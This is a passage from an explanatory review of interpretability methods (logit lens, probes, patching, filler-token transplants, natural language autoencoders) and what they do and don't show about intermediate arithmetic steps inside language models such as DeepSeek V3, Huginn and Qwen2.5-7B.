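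The paper also does not mention excluding prompts in which the intermediate result equals one of the input numbers or the answer. This happens often with such small numbers. The product equals one of the inputs in 159 of the 729 expressions of the form a + b * c with numbers from 1 to 9 (22%), usually because b or c is 1. For a + b / c with a whole-number quotient, the quotient equals one of the inputs in 111 of 207 expressions (54%). In (a + b) * c, the sum equals the answer whenever c is 1. A top-ranked number in these cases could be a copy of the input, as in the readouts of GPT-NeoX, or an early appearance of the answer.

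The range of layers suggests that the count includes some cases of this kind. Llama 3.2-3B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and the readout after layer 27 is the model's output, which was the correct answer on these prompts. An intermediate result that ranked first after layer 27 must therefore have been equal to the answer, unless the stated range also covers looser matches among the top ten tokens.

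The paper does not change the intermediate result directly. It switches off the attention output of one layer at a time and finds that the intermediate result then appears less often, especially for a few layers. But switching off attention can damage the whole calculation. Without it in layer 0, the model got 95.7% of the prompts wrong. The change test requires replacing the 9 with another number and leaving everything else alone.

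So the study gives fairly good evidence that values other than the answer often rank first in the readout in the second half of the model, but weaker evidence that the model calculates with them.

### Values in depth order in DeepSeek V3

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, report a longer sequence in a much larger model, DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. One of their tasks is a small system of equations with invented variable names. In one problem, bec is 50, cad is twice bec minus 21, and the question asks for twice cad minus 29. The intermediate values are 50, 100, 79 and 158, and the answer is 129. The researchers told the model to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

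During a single pass through the model, the logit lens showed the operands in earlier layers and the answer in later ones, matching the order of the calculation. These readouts came from the position where the model produces its answer. The result therefore seems to satisfy the difference, need and order tests, but it is an average over 500 problems, and the order may not hold in each one. Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison as a visual aggregate on a single task.

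Claude's Jacobian lens readouts for arithmetic showed a similar order, and Anthropic writes that the intermediate steps of multi-step problems appear "in the right order".

The steps in such a sequence can also have several surface forms. Brauer and colleagues list high-scoring tokens collected across layers and positions for one problem, apparently a sum of the atomic numbers of neptunium and boron. The list contains "93", "5", 五号 ("number five") and the Chinese word for boron. A reader who took each token for a separate step would count the number five twice.

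To test whether the model uses the values, Brauer and colleagues inserted meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The values then spread across the dot positions in the same depth order as before. The researchers paired problems that had the same arithmetic but a different value for the middle variable (cad in the example). At the positions of 100 dots, they replaced one problem's attention keys and values, which later positions read, with those from the other problem.

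After the transplant, the other problem's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15 in a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens. The model changed its output in 35% of cases, but gave the other problem's answer in only 6%. On simpler problems, such as adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died, the other problem's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 and became the output in 13% of cases.

The rise in rank is good evidence that the dots contain information about specific values, since general damage to the hidden states would not be expected to raise the other problem's answer in particular. The low rate of complete replacement is harder to interpret because the original question was still in the prompt, so the model could use the original numbers to partly undo the change.

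The transplants also can't confirm that the depth order matters, because they replaced the stored states in every layer at once. This doesn't test whether a value in an early layer produces the next value in a later one. The transplants also required filler, whereas the evidence for order, the sequence at the answer position, came from runs without it.

A transplant experiment on sums of two atomic numbers tested the readout more precisely. With 50 dots, the logit lens showed the first number mainly at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 produced 93% of the rise in rank from transplanting all 53, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. In this case the lens identified the right positions, which is some reason to trust what it shows by layer.

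### No clear order in Huginn-3.5B

One might expect a model that runs the same layers repeatedly to show its steps especially clearly. In Huginn-3.5B, hidden states pass through two opening blocks, loop through four recurrent blocks, then pass through two closing blocks called the coda. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran the model with 16 loops on questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and instructed it to give only the answer.

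Huginn answered 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly. For the main comparison, Lu and colleagues kept 67 questions that it got right and for which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits. Both rose quickly in the ranking during the first few loops, with the answer ahead, although Lu and colleagues had expected the intermediate result to rise first. They describe the answer as consistently ranking higher, but also report that the two changed places at around the sixth loop in most examples. They suggest that the model may be re-evaluating the answer in light of the intermediate result, but leave the question open.

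The readouts also depended heavily on which recurrent block Lu and colleagues read from and how they decoded the hidden state. After the fourth block, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", but when they passed the same hidden state through the coda before decoding it, the top tokens were digits. After the first block, the logit lens gave digits, and decoding through the coda gave words such as "answer". Lu and colleagues therefore compared ranks using only the block that worked best with each method.

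Their control was the word "the", whose rank they plotted beside those of the two digits. A digit that played no part in the calculation would have been more informative. If the readout moves towards digits in general during the early loops, every digit will rise, including the intermediate result and the answer. The early rise may therefore reflect only the expected form of the output, not the sum.

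Lu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of steps in Huginn but don't rule them out. Huginn gets four out of five such questions wrong, so it may reach many of its correct answers without working through the steps, in which case there would be no order to find. By comparison, DeepSeek V3 answered 31% of its harder problems correctly without filler, and up to 61% with it.

### Readable values that the model doesn't use

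A readout can show the right value, in the right order, at a position where that value does not affect the answer. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found a clear case with prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To answer, Qwen2.5-7B has to identify the country, which it never writes. From layer 12 onwards, a probe at the last token identified the country with 0.92 to 1.00 accuracy. Yet replacing the whole hidden state at that token with one from another prompt had no effect in Merin's test.

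The model used the country at an earlier position. When Merin replaced only the directions that encode the country there, the answer usually changed to match the new country. This happened 79 percentage points more often than when Merin replaced random directions. The readable copy at the last token was apparently a leftover. Like Merin's probes, a lens readout at the last token shows only that the information is present, so it could mislead in the same way.

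Even the presence of a computed value is hard to establish, because hidden states contain traces of the inputs. Merin changed single tokens in word problems and looked for a difference in the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Every token left a trace, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. A probe for the sum of two numbers may therefore be combining traces of the numbers when the hidden state doesn't contain their sum. This could explain why, in the operator-precedence study, a probe recovered the intermediate result with high accuracy directly after layer 0.

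Merin's remedy is to compare problems that are identical except for the operation. If a model computes a + b when the problem asks for addition, the hidden state should encode a + b more strongly than a − b, and the reverse should hold when the problem asks for subtraction. A general mixture of the two inputs would make both results readable in either case.

Merin's strictest test used two-step problems in which the second equation uses the result of the first. When a model answered these directly, a probe at the last prompt token could read the first result with up to 0.58 accuracy. Merin then replaced the whole hidden state, in every layer, at the five positions between the equation for that result and the token before the answer. In at most 0.3% of pairs, the output changed to the value expected if the model were carrying the first result forward. Replacing the state at an input number's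 own token changed the output in 88 to 90% of pairs. The model seems to have gone back to the inputs instead of relying on the result that the probe could read.

### When the computation happened

The layer a heatmap assigns to a token can be far from the layer where the model worked out the value, as Joshua Batson's patching experiments on multiplication show. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and prompts such as "For example 7x24=168".

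Batson recorded the hidden states at the equals sign and the answer digits for a large set of such problems. He then patched in states for a different answer. Some were averages over all the problems with a given digit in a given place, some were averages over all the problems with a given answer, and some came from a single prompt. The patches took effect over layers 22 to 24, at slightly different depths for different digits and types of patch, but the logit lens readout had barely begun to change by layer 24.

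Someone reading only the heatmap would conclude that the digit first appears in the last four layers, but by then the hidden state already contained everything needed to determine the output. A linear probe gives yet another estimate, because at layer 20, where patching had little effect, it ranked the correct digit first 50.8% of the time and in its top three 90% of the time.

Patching also leaves the exact layer of the computation uncertain, because it only finds the layer by which the answer has reached a particular position in a form that later layers use. The model could have computed the product at an earlier position, such as the last digit of 24, and copied it to the equals sign afterwards. To find the computation, researchers have to compare the state before and after individual blocks, as Feucht and colleagues did when they traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to layer 18. In the closely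 related Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yan never saw the logit lens rank a correct total first before layer 23.

The delay matters for the order test as well. Suppose the model computes value A at layer t_A and value B at a later layer t_B, and that they become readable d_A and d_B layers afterwards. The heatmap shows A before B only if

t_A + d_A < t_B + d_B

If a model computes 9 at layer 14 and 11 at layer 18, but the 9 takes eight layers to become readable and the 11 takes three, then "11" appears at layer 21 and "9" at layer 22, so the readout reverses the order of the steps. Delays of this kind could have hidden real steps in Huginn. They can also make a model that recalled the answer directly appear to have worked it out in steps, if an intermediate result it never used happens to become readable first.

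Delays may also differ between surface forms, so a search limited to digits can find a value several layers later than a search that also includes words.

### Explanations in full sentences

A newer method replaces the single token with a written description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer turns a hidden state into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a hidden state. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed state is close to the original, so the text has to preserve information about the original state.

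The forum post Batson was replying to applied a public version of this method to Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20. The explanations seemed to describe an algorithm. When the model was multiplying 7 by 24 and about to write the "1" of 168, the explanation included 9 * 12 = 108. For the "6" it included 2 * 8 = 16, and for the "8" it included 12 * 14 = 168. The result of each substitute problem has the right digit in the right position, counting from the left. Across all the multiplications tested, the relevant digit of the substitute's stated result matched the model's output in 90.5% of cases, compared with 15% when the pairs were shuffled.

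To check whether the model used what the text described, the author edited the explanations, for example by changing every "6" to a "7". The reconstructor turned the edited text into a hidden state, which replaced the original one. The model then wrote the intended digit in only about 5% of cases. Adding a large multiple of the difference between the two states usually broke the model's output before it produced the intended change.

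This failure is partly explained by the fact that even genuine hidden states from other problems had little effect on the answer at layer 20, so an edited explanation could hardly have done better. The result therefore doesn't prove that the explanations are false, but the change test doesn't support them either. They also do poorly on need, because multiplying 7 by 24 doesn't require 9 * 12. The author adds that the stated results of the substitute problems were rarely correct, which makes it even less likely that the model solved those problems on the way to its answer.

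The verbalizer is a language model that can do simple arithmetic, so it might have completed a calculation that Qwen had only begun. The author tested this with 137 digits that Qwen got wrong. The explanation pointed to the same wrong digit in 88 cases and to the correct one in only 1. The explanations therefore seem to reflect Qwen's state, unless the verbalizer, which started as a copy of Qwen, tends to make the same mistakes.

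The most plausible reading is that the hidden state at layer 20 contains partial information about the next digit, which the verbalizer expresses as a multiplication problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, acknowledges that explanations can be wrong and that claims about a model's internal reasoning are harder to check than claims about its input. The developers look for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and try to confirm findings with independent methods.

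### Reading a heatmap column

Suppose that a 28-layer model answers "2 + 3 * 3 =" correctly and that the logit lens gives these top tokens at the final position:

| Layer | Top token |
|---|---|
| 12 | "3" |
| 17 | "nine" |
| 20 | "9" |
| 24 | "eleven" |
| 28 | "11" |

The top token changes four times, but the column contains at most one intermediate result. The changes from "nine" to "9" and from "eleven" to "11" are changes of form. If the pooled probability of 11 stays high from layer 24 onwards, we can conclude that the answer in the readout is stable by then and only its notation is still changing, but not that the model did the addition in English.

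The "3" at layer 12 is probably copied from the prompt. Only the change from 9 to 11 might be a reasoning step. It passes the difference and order tests, and the usual method of solving the problem needs the 9. Before calling it a step, we would still need to run the comparison with "(2 + 3) * 3 =" and the change test.

Since "nine" leads at layer 17, the hidden state at that position must by then contain something that distinguishes nine from other numbers, though possibly only traces of the two 3s. The model may have worked out the product several layers earlier. Even if neither form of nine had appeared anywhere in the column, the model could still have done the multiplication at another position or in a format that the lens can't read.
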